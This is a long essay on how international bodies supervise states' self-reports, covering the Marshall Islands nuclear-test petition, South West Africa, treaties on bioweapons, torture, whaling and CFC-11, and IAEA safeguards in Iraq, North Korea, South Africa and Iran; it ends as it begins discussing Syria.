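The UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947) put Japan's former islands under United States administration and designated them a "strategic area", the only one the UN ever created. Japan's mandate had forbidden military bases there, but the new agreement expressly allowed the United States to build them. Under Article 13, petitions, visits and reports would apply as they did in other trust territories, except that the United States could decide how far they applied in any area it closed "for security reasons". It could close an area of any size, for any length of time, without anyone else's approval. Article 15 ruled out any change to the agreement without American consent.

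The Security Council, where the United States had a veto, supervised strategic areas. The US representative declined to veto two amendments to the draft agreement because his government was both a permanent member and a party to the agreement. He added that it could withdraw the draft if the amendments passed, but both failed. The United Nations' *Article 83*, another digest of practice, recounts that he also maintained that letting the UN's normal methods apply to the whole territory went further than the Charter required for a strategic area.

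In 1949 the Security Council asked the Trusteeship Council to do the ordinary supervision on its behalf. Over the next five years the Trusteeship Council examined six American annual reports, sent two missions and dealt with 28 petitions. It reported to the Security Council each time, but the Security Council considered none of these reports.

In that period the United States used the closure clause only to keep visiting missions out of Bikini and Enewetak, the two atolls where it tested nuclear weapons. It carried out 67 tests there and moved the inhabitants to other islands. It gave notice of both closures, and the Security Council discussed neither. The closed area was small, but it was the site of the most dangerous thing the United States was doing in the territory.

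On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Bravo, at Bikini. Its yield was nearly 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout drifted over inhabited atolls, including Rongelap and Utirik. American forces evacuated their own personnel from the northern atolls before they helped the islanders.

Seven weeks later the Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee, which acted for the islands' congress between sessions, addressed a petition to the UN. Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, and Atlan Anien, a teacher, helped write it. It carried 111 names; collecting more would have meant a three-month circuit of the atolls by ship. The petitioners described burns, nausea, hair loss and lowered blood counts on Rongelap and Utirik. They also wrote that the people of Bikini and Enewetak had already lost their land, and asked who would be next.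 They wanted the tests to stop. If that was impossible, they asked the United States to move people to safety before each explosion, teach them how to protect themselves, pay for what they lost and train local health workers. They wrote that the people of Rongelap had drunk contaminated water because nobody had told them not to. They added that, apart from this, they had found the American administration the most agreeable in their memory.

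The United States did not try to suppress the petition at the UN. It said it had no objection to a debate, according to the press cable *Islanders' Petition On H-Bomb*. The State Department cleared a statement of regret with the Atomic Energy Commission and two other departments. Heine travelled to New York that July to speak to the Council.

The Council voted much as its membership would suggest. Gerig gives the figures in an internal State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. In the Council's six-member petitions committee, Belgium, Britain and France proposed one resolution, India another and the Soviet Union a third, and all three failed. India also wanted to ask the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal. In the full Council, India's draft lost by seven votes to three, even after the Council had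 deleted its main paragraphs. All six administering states voted against it, including the United States, whose conduct was at issue. The Belgian, British and French draft passed by nine votes to three and became the Council's resolution on the *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954).

The United States promised to return anyone it displaced, without financial loss to them, but it did not stop testing. In March 1956, the Hold-Over Committee told a visiting mission on Majuro atoll that officials had announced more tests, and repeated the requests it had made in 1954. Seventy years after Bravo, many former residents of Bikini and Rongelap were still living in exile.

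Visitors could not enter Bikini, but the Council still learned about the fallout through direct petition, because the fallout had reached people outside the closed area who could describe what it did to them. If it had stayed within the two test atolls, there would have been no residents to complain, because the United States had already moved them out. Neither the petition nor the visits gave the Council a way to judge whether the next test would be safe.

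### South Africa stops reporting

South Africa never placed South West Africa under trusteeship. In 1946 it asked the General Assembly to let it absorb the territory, and the Assembly refused. The following year it told the UN that its parliament wanted the government to keep reporting as it had under the mandate. South Africa soon stopped reporting and argued that the mandate had lapsed with the League. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice, which states are not bound to follow.

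In *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the International Court of Justice rejected South Africa's argument that its mandate over the territory had lapsed. South Africa governed the territory only because of the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, its right to govern would have lapsed too. It could not keep that right without the duties the mandate imposed. As further evidence against South Africa, the Court cited the government's repeated acknowledgements after 1945 that its obligations continued.

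It was harder to decide whether South Africa had to report to the UN, which had not existed in 1920. The judges conceded that nobody had expressly transferred the League's supervisory role to the UN. But they reasoned that the people of the territory still needed the protection supervision was meant to give, and that the UN had an organ doing similar work. The Court held, by twelve votes to two, that South Africa must send the UN its reports and petitions from the territory's inhabitants, and, by eight to six, that it need not place the territory under trusteeship. It also said that the General Assembly's "degree of supervision" should not exceed the League's.

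South Africa refused to comply, and the dispute shifted to what the ceiling on supervision meant. The League's Council had needed unanimity, while the Assembly decided by majority. The International Court of Justice's *Voting Procedure on Questions Relating to Reports and Petitions Concerning the Territory* (1955) found no conflict between majority voting and the ceiling, because the ceiling applied to the measures a supervisor took and not to how it voted.

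A UN committee was examining petitions from South West Africa without comments from South Africa or a South African representative to question, and it wanted to hear petitioners in person. The League of Nations had refused to allow such hearings, but its rapporteur had written in 1927 that the League's Council could adopt an exceptional procedure if the usual means failed to produce the necessary information. In the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), the judges concluded by eight votes to five that the Council could have authorised hearings, so the UN General Assembly could too. The majority reasoned that hearings would not add to South Africa's duties and that it was in South Africa's interest for someone to test the accusations against it.

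The dissenters included Jules Basdevant, who had presided over the Court in 1950. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Badawi and Judges Basdevant, Hsu Mo, Armand-Ugon*, they objected, among other things, that the Assembly had not asked the Court to take South Africa's refusal to cooperate into account. If the majority was right, a host state that agrees to a broadly worded supervisory power has no assurance that the power will stay unused, even after twenty years without use. A host could fairly say that it had agreed to supervision as it knew it. But South Africa had brought the change on itself by withholding the reports and comments that the older procedure relied on.

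In 1966 the Assembly ended the mandate. Its resolution, as reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation, cites the earlier opinions as having established both South Africa's obligations and the UN's supervisory powers. South Africa replied that neither the League's Covenant nor the mandate allowed anyone to revoke it. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the territory's new name, the Court answered that there is a right to end such an arrangement after a serious and persistent breach, even if the text doesn't mention one. By thirteen votes to two, it held that South Africa's presence was illegal and that South Africa must withdraw. South Africa had offered evidence about the purposes of apartheid, but the judges thought it unnecessary because the published laws were enough to show a violation.

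Under the Court's opinions, international supervision continued after the League of Nations, the original supervisor, was dissolved. Supervision could also become stricter in practice, within the powers originally granted, and a host that persistently refused to meet its obligations could lose its right to govern. Despite these opinions, South Africa never resumed reporting, and Namibia became independent only in 1990, forty years after the Court first advised that the reports were due.

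## How have treaties that rely on state reports fared?

A few governments reported under the mandates and trusteeships on territories they held on behalf of the League or the UN. Every member reports on its own conduct at home under most treaties since then. Four of these treaties, on biological weapons, torture, whaling and ozone-destroying chemicals, have long enough records to compare. Governments filed false or incomplete reports under all four. Some of these reports were exposed within about six years, while others went unexposed for more than forty.

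### Biological weapons and the annual return

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has never had inspectors or an organisation that could employ them. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may hold a veto. Even inspectors would often struggle to interpret what they saw, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax.

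In 1986 the members agreed to send one another an annual report, which they call a confidence-building measure. It is due by 15 April for the previous calendar year. Its six forms cover subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

In August 2025 the head of the convention's secretariat told members that 113 of them had filed reports in 2024, the most ever, and that 102 had already filed in 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Thirty-five had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. The convention has 189 members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), so about four in ten filed nothing even in the record year.

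Few officials read the returns that do arrive. When the secretariat surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for the national officials who handle the convention's business, about 29 per cent said they never looked at another country's return, 30 per cent said they hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent said they looked regularly. Outsiders can't make up for this, because about 65 per cent of the 2025 returns were open only to governments. The League's Commission at least questioned someone about every report it examined. A government that leaves a laboratory out of its return to the convention can reasonably expect nobody to ask about it.

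Many omissions may be innocent. The secretariat told members that officials who fill in the forms often have no legal power to demand information from other agencies, and some said they lacked the staff or technical knowledge. In *BWC confidence building measures*, a study based on 53 interviews, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also point to doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and to how little anyone analyses them. The forms have hardly changed since 1991.

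The members designed the returns to reduce suspicion, and the secretariat describes them as "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", so it would be unfair to call them a failed inspection system. They may also help the governments that write them. CBW Events points out that collecting the information makes a government check that it knows what its own laboratories are doing, and brings together ministries that rarely discuss the subject.

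### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak, but some American scientists found the official story plausible because livestock get anthrax and people can catch it from their meat. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could settle the question without access to the city. When members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging reports in 1987, the Soviet Union submitted its own, which did not reveal its biological weapons programme.

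The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. The British and American governments pressed Moscow in private and, in January 1991, sent experts to several Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them, but the experts left convinced that the programme was for weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia admitted to an offensive one in its 1992 return, but gave few details.

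Once researchers could work in Sverdlovsk, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant on the day of the leak, which ruled out meat as the cause. Establishing this had taken thirteen years and a change of government. Further visits under a 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States lapsed before any foreigner had seen Russia's main military laboratories.

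The annual returns had little chance to deter the programme, because it was much older than they were and they had existed for only five years when Russia admitted to it. They also did nothing to expose it. Foreign governments learned what to look for from a defector, and they could test his account through visits.

### The verification talks in 2026

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the convention. The talks stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

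The group met in Geneva in August 2026 for its second-last session. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, while most other delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft. This time the United States also questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or in informal meetings, and had settled the section on the annual returns.

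Verification is further off than that percentage suggests. The nearly finished paragraphs list subjects that a further working group might discuss. Delegates still disagree about whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding, and the draft does not provide for inspections. Members can also withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if the report as a whole fails.

The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The members have recently failed to agree on much less. In December 2025 they could not agree on a programme of work for their own annual meeting, according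 to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), and they closed it on the first of its three planned days.

### Torture and the rival report

Governments have as much reason to hide torture as to hide a biological weapons programme, but torture leaves more witnesses. Under the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, each member must report within a year of joining and every four years after that. The reports go to the Committee against Torture, whose ten members are independent experts rather than government delegates.

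Before the Committee takes up a report, human rights groups and other organisations can send it their own accounts of the same country, known as shadow reports, which it uses to prepare its questions. It then examines a government delegation in public and publishes its conclusions and recommendations, but it cannot force the government to act on them. Many governments report years late. In 2007 the Committee began offering to send its questions first and to accept the answers as the report. The fixed questionnaire, which Britain resisted in 1926, is now partly a way to make reporting easier for governments that are late.

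Shadow reports improve on the League's petitions because they don't pass through the accused government. They still depend on groups that can visit prisoners, collect medical evidence and publish without being imprisoned. Where a government has suppressed such groups, the Committee hears mainly from exiles and international organisations. A separate optional protocol allows international visitors into places of detention, but only in the states that have joined it.

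*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) found that states' participation in treaty reporting on torture was associated with less widespread torture, although critics of human rights treaties have long suspected that reporting is an empty ritual. The finding comes from a statistical analysis of the reports that states had sent to the UN Committee against Torture. Simmons and Creamer describe their study as the first systematic one of how self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights outcomes.

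They theorise that a report matters mostly to people at home, because the review gives campaigners, journalists and members of parliament information and an occasion to use it. As evidence, they point to shadow reports by civil groups, press coverage of the reviews, and legislative activity on torture around the time of a review. If they are right, a report can do some good even when nobody believes it, because the government has had to make claims that its citizens can dispute.

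It is hard to be sure that reporting caused the improvement. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same two scholars, found that whether a state reports depends heavily on what its neighbours do, its commitment to human rights and the capacity of its institutions. A government that has already decided to reform its police might well start reporting for the same reason. Statisticians can measure and adjust for wealth or democracy, but they cannot easily do so for a new justice minister's intentions.

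Torture is also hard to measure. Datasets on it generally draw on accounts by organisations such as Amnesty International, and those accounts depend on access. When a country opens its prisons to lawyers, more abuse comes to light, so the country may look worse in the year it starts to improve. This could hide some of the benefit of state reporting. In a country that is restricting access, the same bias could make torture appear to decline.

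The finding is also an average over many countries. The mechanism that Simmons and Creamer propose needs a press and a parliament with some freedom to act, so we can infer little from it about the effect of reporting under a government that controls both. Their evidence is good enough to reject the claim that self-reporting never matters, but their study was not designed to test whether the reports are accurate.

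### Whales declared and whales killed

Almost no one except the crews witnessed whaling on the high seas. Under the whaling convention of 1946, an international commission set catch limits, and governments reported their catches to a statistical bureau in Norway. Each government also placed its own inspectors on its factory ships, which processed whales at sea.

The Soviet Union falsified its whaling figures for decades. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham reconstructed the catches from Soviet records and estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 and left nearly 179,000 of them unreported. Underreporting was greatest for species under tight limits or full protection. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but killed more than 48,000. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets throughout but did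 little to stop the illegal catch. They worked for the same government that set the fleets' production targets.

Other countries could see that something was wrong. Soviet fleets killed more than 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in two seasons, 1959–60 and 1960–61. These whales migrated past Australia and New Zealand, where shore stations soon found too few to hunt and closed. But the shortage didn't show who had killed the whales. Scientists who tried to work out what had happened used catch figures that included the false Soviet ones, which spoiled the calculations that might have exposed the deception.

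The true numbers survived because the whaling fleets kept accurate records for Soviet officials and scientists, who needed them, and sent invented ones abroad. Some of the biologists also quietly kept copies. Alexei Yablokov, an environmental adviser to Yeltsin, made the fraud public in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and long after its fleets had stopped whaling.

The whaling states had discussed putting foreign observers on one another's ships since the 1950s, and they began in 1972, when Japan and the Soviet Union exchanged observers on their factory ships. The mass falsification largely stopped, though some misreporting continued. Part of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because there were few humpbacks and blue whales left to kill illegally. The two countries also had some reason to be lenient with each other, because they were the main whaling powers still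 in the Antarctic.

Even so, the observers probably deserve much of the credit. A crew can't easily hide a humpback from someone standing on the deck where they cut it up. Soviet inspectors had watched this work for more than twenty years, but they had no reason to tell anyone abroad what they saw. The 1972 scheme put observers on the same decks who answered to another government. It was in effect an inspection right, and catch reports became much more reliable once whaling states had accepted it.

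### The gas that should have been disappearing

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase it out by 2010 at the latest. Each member reports every year how much of the controlled chemicals it makes, imports and exports. The protocol's secretariat has no inspectors to send into factories. By the early 2010s, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero.

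Scientists can check that total without entering any country. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about half a century, long enough to spread around the world. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent of it a year. So if scientists know how much is in the air and how fast it is disappearing, they can calculate how much someone must be adding:

emissions = change in the total amount + amount destroyed

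Suppose, in round figures, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, another 50,000 tonnes must have been emitted that year. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but these should have declined slowly as the old equipment ran out.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They attributed part of the slowdown to changes in air circulation and the rest to a rise in emissions, which they estimated at about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. The difference in concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which meant that the source was in the north. They judged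 that unreported new production was a more likely cause than the demolition of old buildings.

### From the atmosphere to Shandong

A global total can show that some country's report is wrong but not which one. To identify the country, scientists used two stations downwind of China, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The instruments recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. A team led by Matthew Rigby used computer models of the weather to trace the polluted air back to its source.

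The researchers published their results in 2019. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest because large parts of the world have no station downwind. The most useful instruments happened to be in two countries next to the main source.

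In 2018 investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies, and eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and some sellers knew how to avoid inspection. The interviews identified some of the users and their reasons, but air measurements were needed to show how large the problem was.

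Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal workshops and prosecuted some of the people responsible. They also questioned whether the illegal production they had found could explain emissions as large as scientists had measured. The same air stations then recorded a fall in global CFC-11 emissions of about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to around their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China fell back as well. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had also risen and fallen there, which suggests that factories in the region had been making CFC-11 and not just releasing old stocks.

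Soviet officials made up their whaling figures, but China's government may not have known about the CFC-11 production when it filed its reports. Small workshops had good reason to hide it from Beijing as well as from the UN, and there is no public evidence that the state organised them. A government in that position could report everything it knew and still be wrong, and questioning its representative would produce only sincere denials.

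### When outsiders could measure and when they could not

Outsiders exposed the CFC-11 emissions about six years after they began to rise, while the offenders were still active and the government could still stop them. The whaling fraud ordered by the Soviet state continued until few whales were left to protect, and its full extent became known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The biological weapons programme came to light because someone defected, which might easily not have happened.

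The treaty reports were useful in the CFC-11 case because they could be compared with independent measurements of emissions. The declared figure was nearly zero, so the measured rise was a sign of illegal production. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a false return could go undetected for years because nothing visibly distinguished it from a true one. More frequent returns or better forms would not have changed that, although someone who read the returns might have asked more questions.

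Measurement has to be specific enough to identify who is responsible. Australian and New Zealand whalers found that the humpback population had collapsed, but they could not prove who had done it. The scientists who detected the CFC-11 would have been in a similar position without the stations at Gosan and Hateruma. Some measurements are ambiguous however precise they are. An outbreak of anthrax in a city in 1979 was real evidence, but it fitted both a weapons leak and bad meat until researchers could find out where the victims had been.

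Torture falls between these cases. Outsiders can't count the victims, but they can collect testimony, and Simmons and Creamer's results suggest this may be enough to change some governments' behaviour. Testimony is a weaker check than an air sample on any particular number in a report. It also gets scarcer as a government gets more repressive, whereas China could not have stopped CFC-11 from blowing to Jeju.

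The ozone treaty was also an easier case politically. Substitutes for CFC-11 existed, an international fund helped developing countries pay for them, and China gave up little of national importance when it closed foam workshops. A government that valued a secret weapons programme as highly as the Soviet leadership did might have ignored evidence of the same quality. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which are closer to that case, combine state reports with inspectors. Still, the Soviet Union lied about its whale catch for more than two decades and largely stopped once foreigners could count the whales, which suggests that access to evidence matters even when a government is determined to cheat.

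## What did nuclear control learn about undeclared activity?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a permanent staff of inspectors with a legal right to enter nuclear sites, which the League's Commission and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, in Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Yet before 1991 the agency's inspectors missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which they visited twice a year.

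### How inspectors check a declaration

The work starts with bookkeeping. Each plant measures its nuclear material and sends the IAEA an itemised list of what it holds, where and in what form. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency uses these lists to work out whether anything is missing. The basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

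If a store opened the year with 100 kg of uranium, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 89.9 kg, they have to judge whether 100 grams is missing or the instruments are slightly off. The agency measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power stations use fuel below 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent.

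Inspectors can't watch every container in person, so they put seals on some and point cameras at others. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the recordings show nobody moving the containers, inspectors have little need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

Laboratories test small samples to see whether the material is what the operator claims. Since the mid-1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cloths that pick up particles too small to see. In January 2023 they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at a plant where Iran had declared a maximum of 60 per cent. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations.

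These checks are better at testing whether a state's declarations are correct than whether they are complete, because an account can reveal the loss only of material that was recorded in it. The agency had to face that problem in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa at almost the same time. According to the inspectors interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the US government laboratory PNNL, the three cases led to the Additional Protocol, which widened the agency's powers.

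### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Its declared nuclear facilities were at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where inspectors checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The press speculated about the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information.

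In November 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the inspections had indicated no significant diversion of material under safeguards, but that Iraq had nevertheless circumvented the safeguards (Hansard (1991)). Both could be true because Iraq had built most of its programme on uranium it never declared.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Iraq revised its declaration but still left out the sites it had built for the weapons programme. Information from other governments helped inspectors find them. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks removing giant magnets used to enrich uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The United States had enriched uranium this way in the 1940s but dropped the method as inefficient, so few people had been looking for it.

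Even with this access, inspectors did not get a full account quickly. Iraq described its Al Atheer site as a materials factory until 21 October 1991, when it admitted that the site was also used for weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It released much more information about its centrifuges and bomb design only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, left the country.

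Some of the hidden work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, where Iraqi scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium. A former inspector interviewed by PNNL concluded that the agency must look for undeclared material at declared sites. He also recalled that much of the programme's equipment was dual-use, meaning it had ordinary industrial uses too.

### The clock in North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process.

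A laboratory can work out when somebody last purified a sample of plutonium by measuring its ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After one year, a little under 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, and after two years about 9 per cent.

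The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste, which suggested that more existed than North Korea had declared, but the samples could not show how much more. Inspectors thought they might find out at two sites that appeared from American satellite photographs to be waste stores. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which the basic safeguards agreement already allowed it to do. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty.

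The agency had caught a false declaration within months, with far less access than it had in Iraq, because the evidence was in the nuclear material, where North Korean officials could not alter it. But nobody could make North Korea open the two sites, and it carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

### South Africa's production records

South Africa posed the opposite problem. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991, but it did not disclose them until March 1993. Inspectors had to establish whether it had handed over all the uranium it had enriched for weapons.

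They reconstructed the history of the enrichment plant from its operating records, which covered its working life of more than a decade. Physics gave them a check on the paperwork. An enrichment plant sorts uranium but doesn't create any, so:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

If the operators had secretly kept some of the product, the declared amount should not have matched the other two quantities, provided the records and measurements were good enough. Inspectors found apparent discrepancies at first, but after further work they judged that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared. They also interviewed former staff and visited the places where the bombs had been made and stored.

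"Consistent with" is weaker than proof, because measurement errors could mask a small missing amount. South Africa was also an unusually helpful host. It had given up the programme, wanted the world to believe it, and let inspectors visit places it had no duty to open. But it had already destroyed many of its weapon design documents. The first lesson that SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, drew from earlier disarmament inspections was not to destroy evidence before it can be thoroughly analysed.

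### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, related research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see those buildings at short notice, usually 24 hours, and can take samples elsewhere to settle a question. The host may use managed access to protect its secrets.

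Under the basic agreement, the agency mainly checks whether a state has diverted any of its declared material. The protocol gives it some grounds for concluding that nothing undeclared exists. In a later article, the IAEA argued that with such powers in 1991, inspectors could have stopped most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha. That is easy to believe for the undeclared buildings next to the reactors. It is less certain for Iraq's remote sites, where inspectors would first have needed a reason to look. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government with a secret programme might not have signed it.

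### Iran reduces access

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It applied the protocol and accepted extra monitoring, including at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in steps.

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. It also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants. Iran had accepted a newer rule that required design information as soon as it decided to build, whereas the older rule normally let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with both significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that isn't following the newer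 rule.

In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of the 27 cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 others stayed in place under the basic safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The following year Iran let the agency reinstall only a fraction of what it had planned, The Jerusalem Post reported.

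On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-country board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. The United States later joined the attacks, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

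Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, as Grossi told the board in November (IAEA, 2025). Iran then cancelled the agreement that set out how inspections would resume. In February 2026 satellite images showed vehicles entering and leaving a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit, and Iran answered that the site had suffered illegal attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency halted its inspections.

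Inspectors have since been able to enter only the Bushehr nuclear power station. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A joint Western statement that month noted that the agency still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). On 19 November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

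Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered ten days later that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had reminded the board on the day the strikes began that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, though he also insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran's legal case looks weak, but a government whose declared sites have been bombed has an obvious reason not to disclose the location of the next one.

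### Why inspectors cannot simply pick up where they left off

Suppose, as an invented example, that cameras had counted 10,000 centrifuge rotors before they stopped recording, and that the workshops could make up to 300 more a month. Twenty months later there could be anywhere between 10,000 and 16,000. If the host then presents 12,000, inspectors can count every one and still not know whether up to 4,000 more exist. Each further month adds 300 to the possible error. Grossi warned the board of this problem in a statement quoted by Crisis Group. He said that any new baseline would take considerable time and remain uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow with the length of the gap.

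Part of the Iranian gap might once have been recoverable, because some of the cameras kept recording between February 2021 and June 2022, although the agency could not see the recordings. There are no recordings from after the cameras were removed. Grossi said that the agency would first have to establish whether the existing recordings were complete and accurate (The Jewish Press (2022)). According to the IAEA (2022), inspectors left the cameras and data from a Tehran research centre and two Isfahan workshops stored under seal at those sites. Air strikes hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan in June 2025, so some of those recordings may no longer exist.

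According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost track of both centrifuges and enriched uranium. It wrote that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of centrifuge production, but it treated the loss of knowledge about nuclear material as an urgent problem.

The agency is most worried about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, all but 8 kg of which it had verified before the attacks. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. If Iran presented the containers, inspectors could weigh and sample them and compare the total with the last reliable figure. A match would restore most of the agency's lost knowledge of the stock, but a shortfall would be much harder to interpret, because bombs might have buried or scattered some of the material and the agency would have only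 Iran's account of what happened to it.

South Africa's case shows that records can sometimes fill a long gap. But inspectors there could check the records against a physical balance, and no such balance exists for rotors. Purchase orders and workshop logs would help, although the host holds those too.

### Syria's declaration and an unused right

Inspectors have also struggled with Syria's incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw their destruction.

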